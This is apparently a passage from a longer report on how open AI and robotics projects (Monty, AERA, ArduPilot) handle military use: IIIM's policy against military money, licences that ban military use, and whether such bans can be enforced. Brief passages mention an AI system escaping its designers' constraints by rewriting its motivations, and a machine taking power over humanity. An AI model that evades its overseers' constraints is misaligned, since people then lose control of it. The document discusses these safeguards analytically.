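The difference is how much of the work the software does. Armies can run Linux on a drone, but their engineers still have to design the aircraft, write the targeting program and organise production. A general system might do much of this itself, so releasing it would also give armies skills they would otherwise have to hire. The white paper *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes an early version of a system suited to learning a wide range of tasks quickly. Monty has so far shown little of that range and is closer to Linux, so people who wanted to use it in an armed drone would still have to do nearly all the work themselves.

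Ash agreed that the project needs no extra precautions yet but was worried about later versions. Clay likewise said there was still time to adapt, because Monty cannot come close to replacing anyone's job. She did not name an ability that would make the team stop publishing.

Ash did suggest one rule for when to publish. Developers could build models for critical fields and publish proof that they work, but withhold the models until somebody else has a similar one and starts to profit from it. This might discourage companies from investing in research they could not exploit for long. It is less likely to discourage an army, which does not need a profit and would learn from the published proof that the method was worth copying.

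### Steering users through updates

The member who had compared Monty to Linux proposed influencing users without forbidding anything, citing experience with A3Wasteland, a modification of the military video game *Arma 3*. Its developers published it under a strong copyleft licence, and over a hundred communities ran their own versions. Some made changes that spoiled the game for players, which the developers could not prevent. But the communities competed to offer the newest features, so the developers put corrections into the same updates as new content and explained them to the largest communities. Most accepted the corrections and a minority refused.

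The member imagined a working group for Monty that would help steer the technology and perhaps distribute trained models. The method depends on users wanting future releases. Monty's developers merged 197 sets of changes into the main code in the first quarter of 2026, so anyone who keeps a separate version must keep importing the project's work or fall behind. That gives the developers some influence while Monty is improving quickly.

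An army can escape most of this influence because its programmers can copy a useful improvement and delete any safeguard that comes with it. The game's developers could identify the communities and talk to them, but a military laboratory need not tell anyone that it uses Monty. Ash dismissed the comparison with a game as "deeply unserious" and argued that developers outside the community would ignore its restraint whenever this gave them an advantage. The proposal's author acknowledged that it would not stop all bad actors, and it seems better suited to careless users than to determined ones.

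### No published rule on military use or money

The Thousand Brains Project's *About the project* page and its explanation of the licence and patents contain no rule about military users or military funding. Its *Application Criteria* are technical, such as whether a task requires robustness to noise or combining several senses. The project's mission statement on the job site Tech Jobs for Good offers all code and research for use "by anyone to make a positive impact", which expresses a hope about the results but does not exclude anyone.

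Leadholm and colleagues look forward to civilian applications: controlling agricultural pests, maintaining renewable energy equipment and providing medical ultrasound where resources are scarce. The Gates Foundation, the outside funder that Numenta named when it launched the project, is also civilian. But neither a civilian grant nor non-profit status prevents later military funding, since American non-profits such as RAND do research for the Defense Department.

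The project's silence on military use, combined with its MIT licence, has much the same effect as permission, though it does not mean that the staff approve. An army may download Monty, train it to recognise tanks, install it in a weapon and keep its changes secret. The team could also accept a defence contract without breaking any rule it has published.

One of the project's goals for 2026 is a "Solutions Incubator" to encourage people to build demonstrations and applications with Monty. The team could refuse to support weapons projects there without changing the licence or giving up open source. An army would then go without advice from the people who know the system best, but it would still have the code, the patent pledge and hundreds of hours of recorded explanation.

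## AERA and the Icelandic institute that refuses military money

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) has a written policy against taking military money. It also refuses military partners and any project that prepares for war. The institute adopted the policy in August 2015 and reissued it in April 2025. IIIM and a laboratory at Reykjavik University develop AERA, a system that aims at general intelligence and whose code anyone can download. The policy doesn't bind people who download AERA, but IIIM's director helped write the CADIA Clause, a licence term that bars them from using it for military purposes.

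IIIM is a non-profit that tries to bring academic research into industry more quickly. Its founding director, Kristinn R. Thórisson, is a professor at Reykjavik University and a co-founder of the AGI Society. Iceland Review (2015) reported that the institute had started in 2009 and was working with about a dozen companies. One project made artificial limbs adapt better to their wearers, and another produced software for police officers on patrol. IIIM had received 400 million krónur (about $3.1 million) from the Icelandic Centre for Research, and its funding was about half that of similar institutes abroad.

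### How AERA works

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Its designers write a small amount of code, called the seed, and AERA adds to its own program as it gains experience. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) explains that AERA's knowledge consists of models, each with a left-hand pattern, a right-hand pattern and equations. For example, the left side of a model might describe a robot hand at position 2 that receives the command "move 3", and the right side the same hand at position 5. In the equation, the new position equals the old one plus the movement. AERA can use the model forwards, to predict where the hand will end up, or backwards, to work out which command would bring it to position 5. It checks its predictions against what happens, drops models that perform badly and learns the conditions under which others fail.

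*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes one firm limit on how AERA rewrites itself. The system may not change the part that manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints its designers set.

An early AERA prototype learned to conduct a mock television interview by watching two people talk about recycling, according to Computer Weekly's *Icelandic research could revolutionise AI*. Later work applied the same learning method to a robot arm that grasps objects of different sizes and shapes. In IIIM's *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?* (2024), Thórisson says a valid test of AGI would measure whether a system can learn by itself, innovate, pursue new objectives, and explain and predict what it encounters; he does not define AGI by jobs or economic value. The institute considers AERA capable of passing such a test, but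 Thórisson does not expect general intelligence soon. The software is also unfinished, and the project's public code page, OpenAERA, lists functions that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as resolving two contradictory predictions.

AERA's design would have some appeal for an army. Nivel and colleagues wanted it ultimately to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. They also wanted it to work for long periods without its designers, in surroundings that nobody can fully describe beforehand, and to keep pursuing its main goals when resources run short. An unmanned vehicle that has lost contact with its operators needs much the same abilities. But AERA may respond differently to the same situation as it learns, so the team excluded missions that require strictly predictable behaviour, which many commanders would want from a weapon.

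### Why Thórisson wanted a policy

IIIM (2015) published the policy in its newsletter, together with an essay in which Thórisson compares AI with nuclear power, which people can also use for good or evil. He describes two ways AI might lead to catastrophe. In the first, a machine acquires a will of its own and enslaves or kills humanity. He argues that this scenario depends on assumptions about the motives and structure of future AGI, which nobody can yet know. He told Iceland Review that the scenario was still science fiction.

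In the second, people use AI against other people, which he considers "much more plausible" because it has historical parallels. His main example is spying. During the Cold War, governments hired hundreds of thousands of citizens to spy on their neighbours. He expected that a few PCs could soon do the same work, and that one person with AGI might accomplish more than an army of spies. He also notes that a state can keep AI secret and still benefit from it, while the power of nuclear weapons lies mainly in the threat to use them.

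His case against the first danger is weaker than his case for the second. If nobody can know a future AGI's motives, nobody can rule out dangerous ones. Two years earlier, his own team had guarded against a milder version of the problem by barring AERA from rewriting its motivations. But the case for refusing military work does not depend on this dispute, since an army could misuse even a perfectly obedient machine.

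IIIM aimed the policy at state surveillance as much as at war. On its website, IIIM (2015) cited the US Patriot Act, which gave American agencies access to private citizens' data, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency. In an argument about arms races, the policy's preamble also states that armies pay for a large share of AI research and that a better balance between military and civilian work might reduce the chance of conflict. An institute of IIIM's size can hardly shift that balance alone, so Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) interpreted the policy as an attempt to persuade other laboratories to follow.

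Thórisson told Robohub that such a policy suited a country with no standing army and almost no history of war. The policy probably also cost the institute less than it would cost an American laboratory, because the military is one of the field's main sources of income in the United States and Iceland has no army of its own to offer contracts.

### The policy clause by clause

The first clause states IIIM's aim, which is to advance scientific understanding and help people apply it for the benefit of humankind. The second forbids any project or activity intended for one of four purposes:

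- to injure people or cause them severe emotional distress (2a)
- to invade their privacy or violate their human rights, as the United Nations defines those rights (2b)
- to serve unlawful activities (2c)
- to commit or prepare for an act of violence or war (2d).

The last of these covers much more than weapons, since a strict reader would count even training drivers and stocking spare parts as preparation for war. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance was far narrower. IIIM's privacy clause also applies to civilian customers. It would forbid a project to spy on citizens, whichever agency ordered it, but it did not prevent the institute from working with the Icelandic police.

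The second clause depends on what a project is "intended" to do. If IIIM builds a better controller for artificial knees and an army later uses the method in a walking robot, the institute has kept its promise. Clause 2.1 makes the test somewhat stricter by requiring IIIM to stay out of a project, alone or with others, if there is "any reasonable evidence" of a forbidden purpose. IIIM therefore does not need proof, or an admission from the customer, to refuse.

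Clause 2.2 rules out military funding, defined as funds "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda" or for preparing or committing an act of war. Because the definition depends on the purpose of the money, some cases are doubtful. A researcher could argue, for example, that the DARPA money for Ben Goertzel's project on suicide among soldiers served health and not a military agenda. A company could also fund research with both civilian and military uses without stating the military one.

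Clause 2.3 closes part of this gap by restricting which organisations IIIM can work with. IIIM will not collaborate with any organisation that military authorities control, which would probably exclude DARPA whatever the project's purpose. It also will not collaborate with any organisation whose existence or operation is explicitly sponsored by military money, "whether in part or in whole".

### The 5-15 rule

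Clause 2.3 then sets a separate test for civilian institutions that have carried out military-funded projects. IIIM rejects such a partner if military funds sponsored 15% or more of its projects over the past five years. The table applies this "5-15 rule" to some invented partners and compares it with the stricter rule Robohub described, under which IIIM refuses any organisation "even partially funded by military means within the last five years".

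| Projects in five years | Military-funded | Share | 5-15 rule | Rule in Robohub's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% | Acceptable | Excluded |
| 40 | 6 | 15% | Excluded | Excluded |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2,000 | 299 | 14.95% | Acceptable | Excluded |

The rule excludes a small company with one army contract but accepts a large university with 299. It also counts projects rather than money. If the partner with 40 projects has 5 military ones worth $10 million each and 35 civilian ones worth $200,000 each, armies provide $50 million of its $57 million, or about 88%, and it still passes. A partner with 6 military projects out of 40 could pass by splitting one civilian project in two, which would lower the military share to 6 out of 41, or 14.6%.

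Tolerating partners with some military projects makes practical sense. By IIIM's own account, armies fund a significant part of the world's AI research, so a complete ban would cut the institute off from many universities. A percentage limit is also something staff can check.

But the 5-15 rule is hard to reconcile with the sentence before it. If the army funds 5 of a university's 40 projects, military money sponsors the university's operation at least "in part", so the earlier sentence seems to exclude a partner that the 5-15 rule accepts. One could resolve the conflict by applying the earlier sentence to an organisation's core budget and the 5-15 rule to individual projects at an otherwise civilian institution. The words "existence or operation" give this reading some support, but the policy does not state it, and Robohub's version follows the stricter sentence and omits the 15% threshold.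 Staff applying the policy in good faith could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same partner.

### What changed in April 2025

IIIM now calls the document *A Civilian A.I. Policy*. It rewrote the introduction and parts of the preamble but left every numbered clause unchanged.

| | August 2015 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ethics Policy for Peaceful R&D | Civilian A.I. Policy |
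| Examples of familiar AI | Siri, Google's search engine, IBM's Watson | ChatGPT, AlphaFold, humanoid robots |
| Surveillance | Names Snowden and the National Security Agency | Refers to brave individuals and to governments in general |
| Military share of AI research | A large portion of the most advanced research | A significant portion of basic research |
| Claim to be first | No other laboratory had such a policy, as far as IIIM knew | The first of its kind, as far as IIIM knows, and perhaps still unique |
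| Clauses 1 to 2.3, with the 5-15 rule | In force | Unchanged |

The new title narrows the emphasis from peace to civilian use but does not change what the institute may do. The conflict inside clause 2.3 also remains. Thórisson wrote in 2015 that "the details of execution remain to be fleshed out". Ten years later, the policy still assigns no one to examine partners and has no rule for what happens if a partner takes on too much military work halfway through a project.

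IIIM may well have been the first AI laboratory to adopt a policy of refusing military money, but it was following an older tradition. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a paper from a forum of scientists, describes how many universities and research institutions committed themselves to peaceful work in their charters after the Second World War. In its own introduction, IIIM praises Japanese universities for avoiding military research for over half a century.

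The same paper warns that some governments and the European Commission have published reports questioning civil clauses, which could blur the line between peaceful and military research. This might become a problem for IIIM, because the European Union funded AERA's early development from 2009 to 2012. If one public fund supports both kinds of research, the institute will find it harder to decide whether a grant is "explicitly intended" for a military agenda.

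### Evidence that the policy is in use

IIIM's staff and board supported the policy unanimously, according to the newsletter. A few weeks after its release, Thórisson told Iceland Review that people who had already thought about the issue were overwhelmingly positive. Other researchers had given little feedback, which surprised him a bit.

Neither IIIM's announcements nor the press accounts name a partner the institute turned away or a grant it returned. This is weak evidence against the policy, since an institute has little reason to embarrass a partner it has refused, and armies may never have approached it. Robohub credited IIIM with rejecting "billions of dollars of contracts", but that figure describes the whole market for military technology, and there is no sign that anyone offered the institute such sums.

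None of AERA's known funders is an army. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* lists the European Union, Reykjavik University, IIIM itself and, since 2019, the network equipment maker Cisco Systems. Cisco's grant came after IIIM adopted the policy, so it would have been a natural test of the 5-15 rule, but neither OpenAERA nor Computer Weekly mentions whether the institute applied it. Manufacturers are hard to assess under a rule that counts sponsored projects, because an army that buys a company's standard equipment is a customer and not obviously a sponsor.

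### The CADIA Clause

The policy has no rule about publishing. It does not require IIIM's researchers to keep their code from armies or to attach conditions when they release it.

The CADIA Clause could fill that gap. It is named after the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents, the Reykjavik University laboratory that develops AERA with IIIM. Thórisson and Brent Britton created the clause as a paragraph, with its own icon, that any developer can insert into a software licence. According to the 2015 newsletter, it relies on copyright law to restrict users from using the software for military purposes or unethical activities. Because of this restriction, a program that carries the clause is no longer open source in the strict sense.

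It is less clear how widely developers have used the clause. The newsletter that promotes it does not name any software released under it, and the 2025 policy does not mention it. The introductory page of the AERA repository names no licence, and OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* do not discuss military use. AERA may still have the clause, because developers usually put licence terms in a separate file or at the top of each source file. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of public code, lists the licence of one copy of AERA's programming language, Replicode, only as "other". That label would fit a standard licence with an added paragraph, but also many other texts.

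Even if every file carries the clause, IIIM would find it as hard to enforce as any other licence term of this kind. But users would at least know what the developers refuse. A civilian company that wanted to respect their wishes, or had cautious lawyers, might decline to build a military product on AERA.

### When an army downloads AERA

Anyone can obtain AERA without asking IIIM. OpenAERA's *Installation Guide* gives instructions for copying the code from GitHub and opening it in an ordinary programming tool on a Windows computer. The copy of Replicode in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue has been on a separate GitHub account since August 2013, two years before the policy, and would remain there if IIIM deleted its own repository. Open Hub's *replicode* page lists six contributors and marks the code as inactive.

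If a military laboratory downloaded the code, IIIM would not have broken its policy. The limit on AERA's self-improvement would not prevent military use either. It stops the system from changing its own motivations, but the laboratory would write the seed and could give the system any goals.

An approved partner could cause a similar problem. A university with 5 military projects out of 40 could work with IIIM on a civilian project, learn how AERA works and then use it in one of its military projects. IIIM would have to withdraw from any joint work if it found reasonable evidence of this, but the university's staff would still know what they had learned. The policy does not require partners to promise anything in advance.

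The refusal to collaborate may still matter more for AERA than it would for a finished language model. EdgeRunner's engineers could adapt OpenAI's open-weight model without OpenAI's help because many programmers know how to retrain such models. Few people know Replicode. According to OpenAERA's *Replicode* page, a very small team made the language, which is incomplete and comes without support or manuals. Only one set of examples really works, according to the repository's notes for new users, because the syntax has changed since the others were written. Without help from Thórisson's team, even good programmers hired by an army could lose months to problems the team could explain in an afternoon.

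This obstacle exists because AERA is immature, and the team is trying to remove it. When Cisco's grant began, Thórisson told Computer Weekly that he hoped to release more code as open source, run more demonstrations and build a community of researchers around AERA. If he succeeds, more people outside IIIM, who are not bound by its policy, will be able to teach an army to use AERA.

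## Licences that forbid military use and whether they can be enforced

The CADIA Clause is one of several licence terms meant to keep published software away from armies. Programmers have been writing such terms since at least 2006. Software that carries one is not open source by the usual standard, and no court appears to have enforced one. Armies have widely used open robotics software, including an autopilot whose developers refuse to support weapons.

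### Why a military ban makes a licence non-open

The usual standard for open-source licences is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions. Clause 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out any term that stops people from using a program "in a specific field of endeavor", which includes warfare. Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) calls these terms "field of use" restrictions and explains that a licence containing one cannot be approved as open source. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so a developer cannot get around clause 6 by excluding the army by name. A licence may remind users of their country's export laws, but it may not make compliance with those laws one of its terms.

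The Open Source Initiative says it wrote clause 6 mainly to keep commercial users in the community, and clause 5 so that as many kinds of people as possible could contribute. Neither reason has much to do with war, so an opponent of war could accept both and still want an exception for weapons.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the widely used copyleft licence called the GNU General Public License (GPL), rejects a ban on military use. It defends what it calls freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The FSF's list of frequently asked questions, which amachutechie (2010) uploaded for translation into Tamil as *www/licenses gpl-faq.ta.html*, includes a question from a developer who wants to use the GPL and also ban military use. The FSF answers no, "because those two goals contradict each other". Version 3 of the GPL allows only a few kinds of added terms,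 and users may remove any others. If a programmer adds "not for military use", an army may delete the sentence and keep the code. OpenCog's Affero licence has the same rule, so Goertzel could not simply attach a ban to it.

A developer may reuse the GPL's wording in a new licence that forbids military use, but only under another name and without the GPL's preamble. The Free Software Foundation states in *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions* that it can enforce its copyright and trademark against altered versions of its licences.

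### Whether developers should control what users do

Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, argues against all use restrictions in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He says that states enforce licences, so a state that wants to torture people will ignore a licence that forbids torture. American courts have dismissed lawsuits by torture victims on grounds of national security, and he expects them to dismiss a software developer's lawsuit in the same way.

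Stallman also argues that people disagree about which uses are wrong. He is not a pacifist and would oppose a "no military use" term. He has supported efforts to convince armies to adopt free software, because they can check it for back doors. If every developer added a personal rule, he writes, one program might forbid meat processing and another might allow the processing of any vegetable except spinach, and users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components.

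The more components a program uses, the more likely it is that at least one carries a use restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that a program depends on 300 components and that 1% of all components are restricted. If the restrictions are spread at random, the chance that the program contains at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A company's lawyers might therefore object to use restrictions even if few components carry them. The objection would be weaker if developers agreed on one standard clause, because the lawyers would have to study it only once.

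Stallman's moral argument is that software is like a pen, and a pen's maker should not control what people write with it, even if someone writes an order to torture a dissident. He does let developers choose which features to build. That choice is more useful to someone writing a text editor than to someone building a general intelligence, which has no separate military feature to leave out.

Jaeger and Geiger, who work on AI at the University of Tübingen, answer in *Civil Software Licenses* that this idea of freedom considers only the user. They point out that a weapon takes away the freedom or the life of the person it is used against. This is a fair reply to the comparison with pens, since the buyer is not the only person affected.

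Jaeger and Geiger are less convincing when they respond to the Open Source Initiative's statement that giving everyone freedom "means giving evil people freedom, too". They reply that actions are evil rather than people, that decent users lose nothing when a licence forbids evil actions, and that most such actions are illegal anyway. But if the law already forbids them, a licence term adds little, as Stallman says about fraud. And war is often lawful for the army that fights it, which is why Jaeger and Geiger wanted a special clause.

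### From GPU to the Hippocratic License

In 2006, the developers of GPU, a program for sharing computing power among many machines, added a pacifist clause to the GPL. Gasperson, writing for Linux.com, quotes its rule that nobody may modify or run the program "to harm any human being" or allow harm through inaction. The developers took the rule from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics is almost the same.

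Tiziano Mengotti, the clause's main supporter, told Gasperson that it was aimed at military use because open-source operating systems could steer warplanes and rockets. He compared it to the ban on commercial use in amateur radio, which he said almost every operator respects. His colleague Rene Tegel sympathised but was not sure that the clause belonged in a licence. Tegel added that the Dutch owed their freedom from the Nazis to an alliance of armies. Both acknowledged that the clause conflicted with the Open Source Definition. Stallman opposed it too, but did not think anyone could dismiss it as legally void. The GPL did not let users remove added restrictions until version 3, a year later.

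The clause does not mention armed forces. Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* asks what would stop someone from using the software to model nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. An air-defence unit could even cite the clause in its favour, since people may be harmed if the unit fails to shoot down a missile.

In *non-military use license*, gilemon (2007) asked the Open Source Initiative's mailing list how the GPU experiment had ended. The writer, from a laboratory in Genoa, wanted to publish a cognitive framework already used in robots, but partners feared that the military industry would misuse it.

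Nine years later another developer, brean (2016), drafted the *Non-Military Open Source License* for projects such as mobile robots and listed the problems with it. The draft does not settle whether to ban systems capable of killing or systems intended to harm people. The first ban would cover an ordinary car, and the second would allow most systems until somebody proved the intention. The draft also leaves open whether to allow robots that help army doctors, carry military supplies or come from research with military funding. It had 13 stars and no forks on GitHub.

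Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) bases most of its terms on human rights. Its standard terms forbid killing "without lawful cause", which would still allow much ordinary warfare. Developers who want to exclude armies must add an optional module that bars any entity "which conducts military activities", along with its representatives, agents and affiliates, so it covers non-combat staff as well as soldiers who fight.

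The module is less clear about companies that supply armies. Jaeger and Geiger note that it does not forbid building weapons, although a court might decide that a missile manufacturer is an army's agent. The optional module on law enforcement is stricter and excludes anyone who sells goods or services to the police. A licence with both modules would therefore exclude a shop that sold paper to a police station, but might not exclude a missile manufacturer.

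### Responsible AI Licenses and the Civil Clause

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) apply the same idea to AI models, data and code. They restrict uses such as surveillance and crime prediction, according to a 2026 report on the technology news site Slashdot. McDuff and colleagues cite a study in which the share of models with such licences grew from close to zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. According to the same study, the lack of standard terms can cause confusion. Because the clauses vary between licences, an army cannot tell from a RAIL label alone whether it may use the model.

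Some lawyers and free-software advocates are critical of these licences. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, examined a popular version and questioned how far it was meant to act against unethical uses and how far to express concern about them. In April 2026 the FSF went further, calling the licences "nonfree and unethical" and arguing that anyone who wants software to reduce social injustice should oppose them (wxie, 2026, *RAIL*).

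Jaeger and Geiger kept their Civil Clause short so that programmers could understand it quickly. Software under it "may not be used in or built into weapons", and nobody may sell it to "entities legally authorized to initiate force against persons" or let them use it. Those entities include armies, police forces, intelligence services and private security companies. Jaeger and Geiger excluded whole institutions because a surveillance drone can find targets without carrying a weapon. The clause is available as an addition to the MIT and Apache licences.

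The licence also has a limited copyleft rule, under which people who change the software may choose their own terms as long as they keep the clause. A company may put the software in a smartphone even if another department makes warships, but nobody may later build the phone into a warship. A university may use the software for military-funded research on general object recognition, but not for research on drone combat, and the army that funded the research may not use the resulting software.

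The table applies five of these licences to three invented users. The verdicts are based only on the wording, since there are no court rulings to draw on. The BSD No Military License adds a sentence to a common permissive licence, excluding use in the design, construction, operation and maintenance of "any military facility".

| Licence | An army's payroll office | A private missile factory | Armed police |
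|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's modified GPL | Probably allowed | Forbidden if it helps the missile cause harm | Forbidden if it helps them cause harm |
| BSD No Military License | Probably forbidden on a base | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Hippocratic License with the military module | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed unless they violate its human-rights terms |
| RAIL | Depends on the clauses chosen | Depends on the clauses chosen | Depends on the clauses chosen |
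| Civil Clause | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Civil Clause is the only one that clearly covers all three, but its breadth will put off some developers who oppose war but would let the police use their software to find missing children.

Jaeger and Geiger say that the law has not settled whether the Civil Clause applies to a language model trained on code that carries it. They recommend assuming that it does and adding the clause to the model's licence. A developer who disagreed could train a model on such code and sell it to an army, and a court would have to decide whether the model is a derivative work before enforcing the clause.

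### From detection to judgment

A developer who wants to enforce a ban must first find out about the military use. Even the GPL lets an organisation change a program and use it internally without telling anyone, as the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* explains. An army can also classify its version, so the developer will probably depend on a leak, a journalist or a video of the weapon in use.

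Somebody must also have the right to sue. That is normally the copyright owner, and a large open project can have hundreds of owners, each with rights to a few files. Jaeger and Geiger advise users with doubtful cases to ask the author, on the principle "No plaintiff, no lawsuit". By the same principle, an army faces no lawsuit if the author has lost interest or cannot pay a lawyer. The Hippocratic License tries to let people harmed through a user's supply chain sue as well. A worker in the user's factory would seem to qualify. A civilian injured by a bomb could cite the phrase "communities impacted by violations", but it is hard to predict how a court would respond.

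The plaintiff must then show that the user broke a binding term. American courts distinguish conditions of the permission from separate promises. A user who breaks a condition has no permission and infringes the copyright, while one who breaks a promise usually faces only a contract claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model railway software, a federal appeals court held that terms in an open-source licence were conditions. The Hippocratic License and the Civil Clause both describe their restrictions as conditions, presumably because of this distinction.

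The railway case is a limited precedent because its terms governed how people copied and distributed the code, which copyright law plainly covers. A ban on military use governs what people do with a program while it runs, and Stallman argues that such a term stretches copyright. The parties could also dispute the meaning of the words. The Civil Clause does not define "weapon" and treats most cases as obvious, but lawyers could argue over whether the word covers software that plans the route of an unarmed supply truck through a battlefield.

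Finally, enforcement depends on whether a court can order a useful remedy. The Hippocratic License gives a user who receives a complaint 30 days to correct the violation before losing permission to use the software, and many military operations end sooner than that. The licence also entitles the developer to an injunction, but a court cannot issue one against the government where the law does not allow it.

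### Suing the contractor instead of the army

Jaeger and Geiger accept that many countries protect their armies from such lawsuits or limit the remedy to money, but they argue that this matters less than it seems. Open software usually needs changes before it is useful in a weapon, and armies generally buy weapons from companies instead of building them. Those companies do not necessarily share the army's immunity. A company that breaches the licence causes economic harm, because the developer could have sold it a separate licence, and it exposes itself to an expensive lawsuit. Jaeger and Geiger add that they are not lawyers and that whether such licences can be enforced will vary by country.

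In the United States, section 1498(b) of title 28 of the US Code blocks much of this route. The procurement rule that would limit a complaint about an American army laboratory is based on the same statute. When a contractor infringes with the government's consent, the developer can likewise sue only the United States, and only for money.

The table gives the probable results for a drone that contains software under the Civil Clause.

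| Who builds the drone | Whom the developer could sue for infringement | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A US contractor, for the US Army and with its consent | The United States | Money |
| A US company, as a prototype it has not yet offered to any government | The company | Money and perhaps an injunction |
| A US company, for a private security firm | The company | Money and perhaps an injunction |
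| A German company, for the German army | Depends on German law | Depends on German law |

Jaeger and Geiger's argument therefore works best before the US government becomes involved, or when it never does. The argument still has some use, because a start-up that hopes to sell drones to the army must first build one, and investors may ask whether it has the right to use all its software.

A software company has tested the American remedy, though in a dispute over payment rather than ethics. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, a German company claimed that the US Navy had installed its 3D graphics program on hundreds of thousands of computers without tracking the copies as agreed. The company won on appeal in 2021, and in 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, a small fraction of what it had sought. Stallman's prediction that courts would dismiss any such suit therefore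 seems too pessimistic when the use is not secret. However, the company gained no power to stop the Navy from using the program.

Money is a poor remedy for a developer who objects to weapons. Courts may base compensation on the price the parties would have agreed for a licence. A developer who sells licences to arms manufacturers can show such a price, but one who would refuse any offer cannot. The government can in effect buy the permission that the developer refused to give. Jaeger and Geiger's point about economic harm therefore helps developers who are willing to deal with the arms industry more than those who are not.

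Jaeger and Geiger cite no case in which a court enforced a ban on military use. For now, such a ban depends on voluntary compliance. They expect many people to respect an author's wishes without the threat of a lawsuit, and they hope the ban will make autonomous weapons more expensive to develop. But a contractor that avoids restricted software pays only the extra cost of the nearest unrestricted alternative, and in AI and robotics there is often a good one.

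### ArduPilot and the attack on Russian airfields

ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot for drones, boats and other unmanned vehicles. It uses version 3 of the GPL, so its developers could not add an effective ban on military use without changing the licence, which would require the agreement of a great many contributors. They instead adopted a Developer Code of Conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), in which members of the development team pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the software. They also may not design, test or use such weapons, even when they are not representing the project. The maintainers can reject code and ban contributors who break the rule.

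ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants. Its guidelines forbid them to write code that supports weaponization.

None of this applies to someone who only downloads the autopilot. In a discussion on the project's forum titled *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user reported seeing military drones with parts from the ArduPilot community and asked whether the developers knew. A member replying for the development team called this regrettable and confirmed that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The member wrote that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses.

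Even refusing to write weapons code is difficult. Another member had always disliked ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because aiming them requires the same calculation as aiming a bomb. The developers also support search and rescue, and the person who replied for them admitted that the line between such uses and weapons can be thin. One participant in the discussion instead praised drones running ArduPilot for defending civilians and argued that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty.

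On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used small drones to attack bombers and other aircraft deep inside Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the attack targeted five airbases and damaged or destroyed aircraft at four. The drones relied on ArduPilot for navigation, which let them stay on course autonomously, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Reports also suggested that the Ukrainians had used old Russian aircraft in museums to train AI to find the planes' weak spots.

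One of ArduPilot's creators, Chris Anderson, wrote on LinkedIn, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* describes the original creators as in awe. The attack did not break the code of conduct unless a member of the development team knowingly helped. A ban in the licence would hardly have changed the outcome, because a country fighting an invasion is unlikely to give up an effective weapon over a copyright dispute, and many opponents of war would not want it to.

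### Betaflight and the military version of ROS

Other robotics projects have had similar experiences. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), roboticist Ludovic Righetti and Vincent Boulanin, who studies weapons policy at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight controller, in kamikaze drones. Armed groups such as the Islamic State have also misused commercial drones and open-source software for almost a decade.

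ROS, the Robot Operating System, provides standard software that lets a robot's sensors, motors and programs exchange information. Its developers intended it for civilian use, but a version called ROS-M now supports the development of military robots. Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and other companies in which it pledged not to weaponize mobile robots and said it did not support others who do. The letter is stricter than ArduPilot's rule in one respect, because it also expresses disapproval of other people's weapons, but it has no more effect than that rule on people who already have the code.

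Some open-source developers take the opposite view. Auterion, a drone software company that contributes its improvements to open projects, promises in its *Code of ethics* not to withhold technology from democratic institutions. It refuses to work with governments that are not democratically elected or lack a free press. Auterion can choose its customers on this basis, but any government can obtain the improvements it publishes.

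### Recommendations for open robotics

Righetti and Boulanin want developers to consider how easily someone could misuse a particular release. They do not want roboticists to stop publishing, and they do not treat every military use as misuse. A theoretical paper takes more work to misuse than a tested software package, and a surgical robot is less likely to cause large-scale harm than flight-control software. They warn that general models that work in many kinds of robot are becoming more "misuse-ready" because users need less engineering skill to adapt them. An AGI that could operate any machine would be the extreme case.

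Their example of a risk assessment rates the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. A score of 6 or 9 requires strong measures. The method's weakness is that an unlikely disaster scores 3 (1 × 3), the same as a likely nuisance. A score of 3 is also listed as low risk in the explanation beside the matrix but as medium risk in the matrix itself. Developers of very capable AI would need a finer scale, because unlikely disasters are among their main concerns.

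The paper recommends four kinds of action:

- **Education:** universities should discuss dual use in ordinary robotics courses as well as in separate ethics classes.
- **Risk assessment:** funders could require it, and conferences and journals could reward it.
- **Control of high-risk material:** preprint servers could screen papers, and some code repositories could ask users to prove who they are and state what they want the code for.
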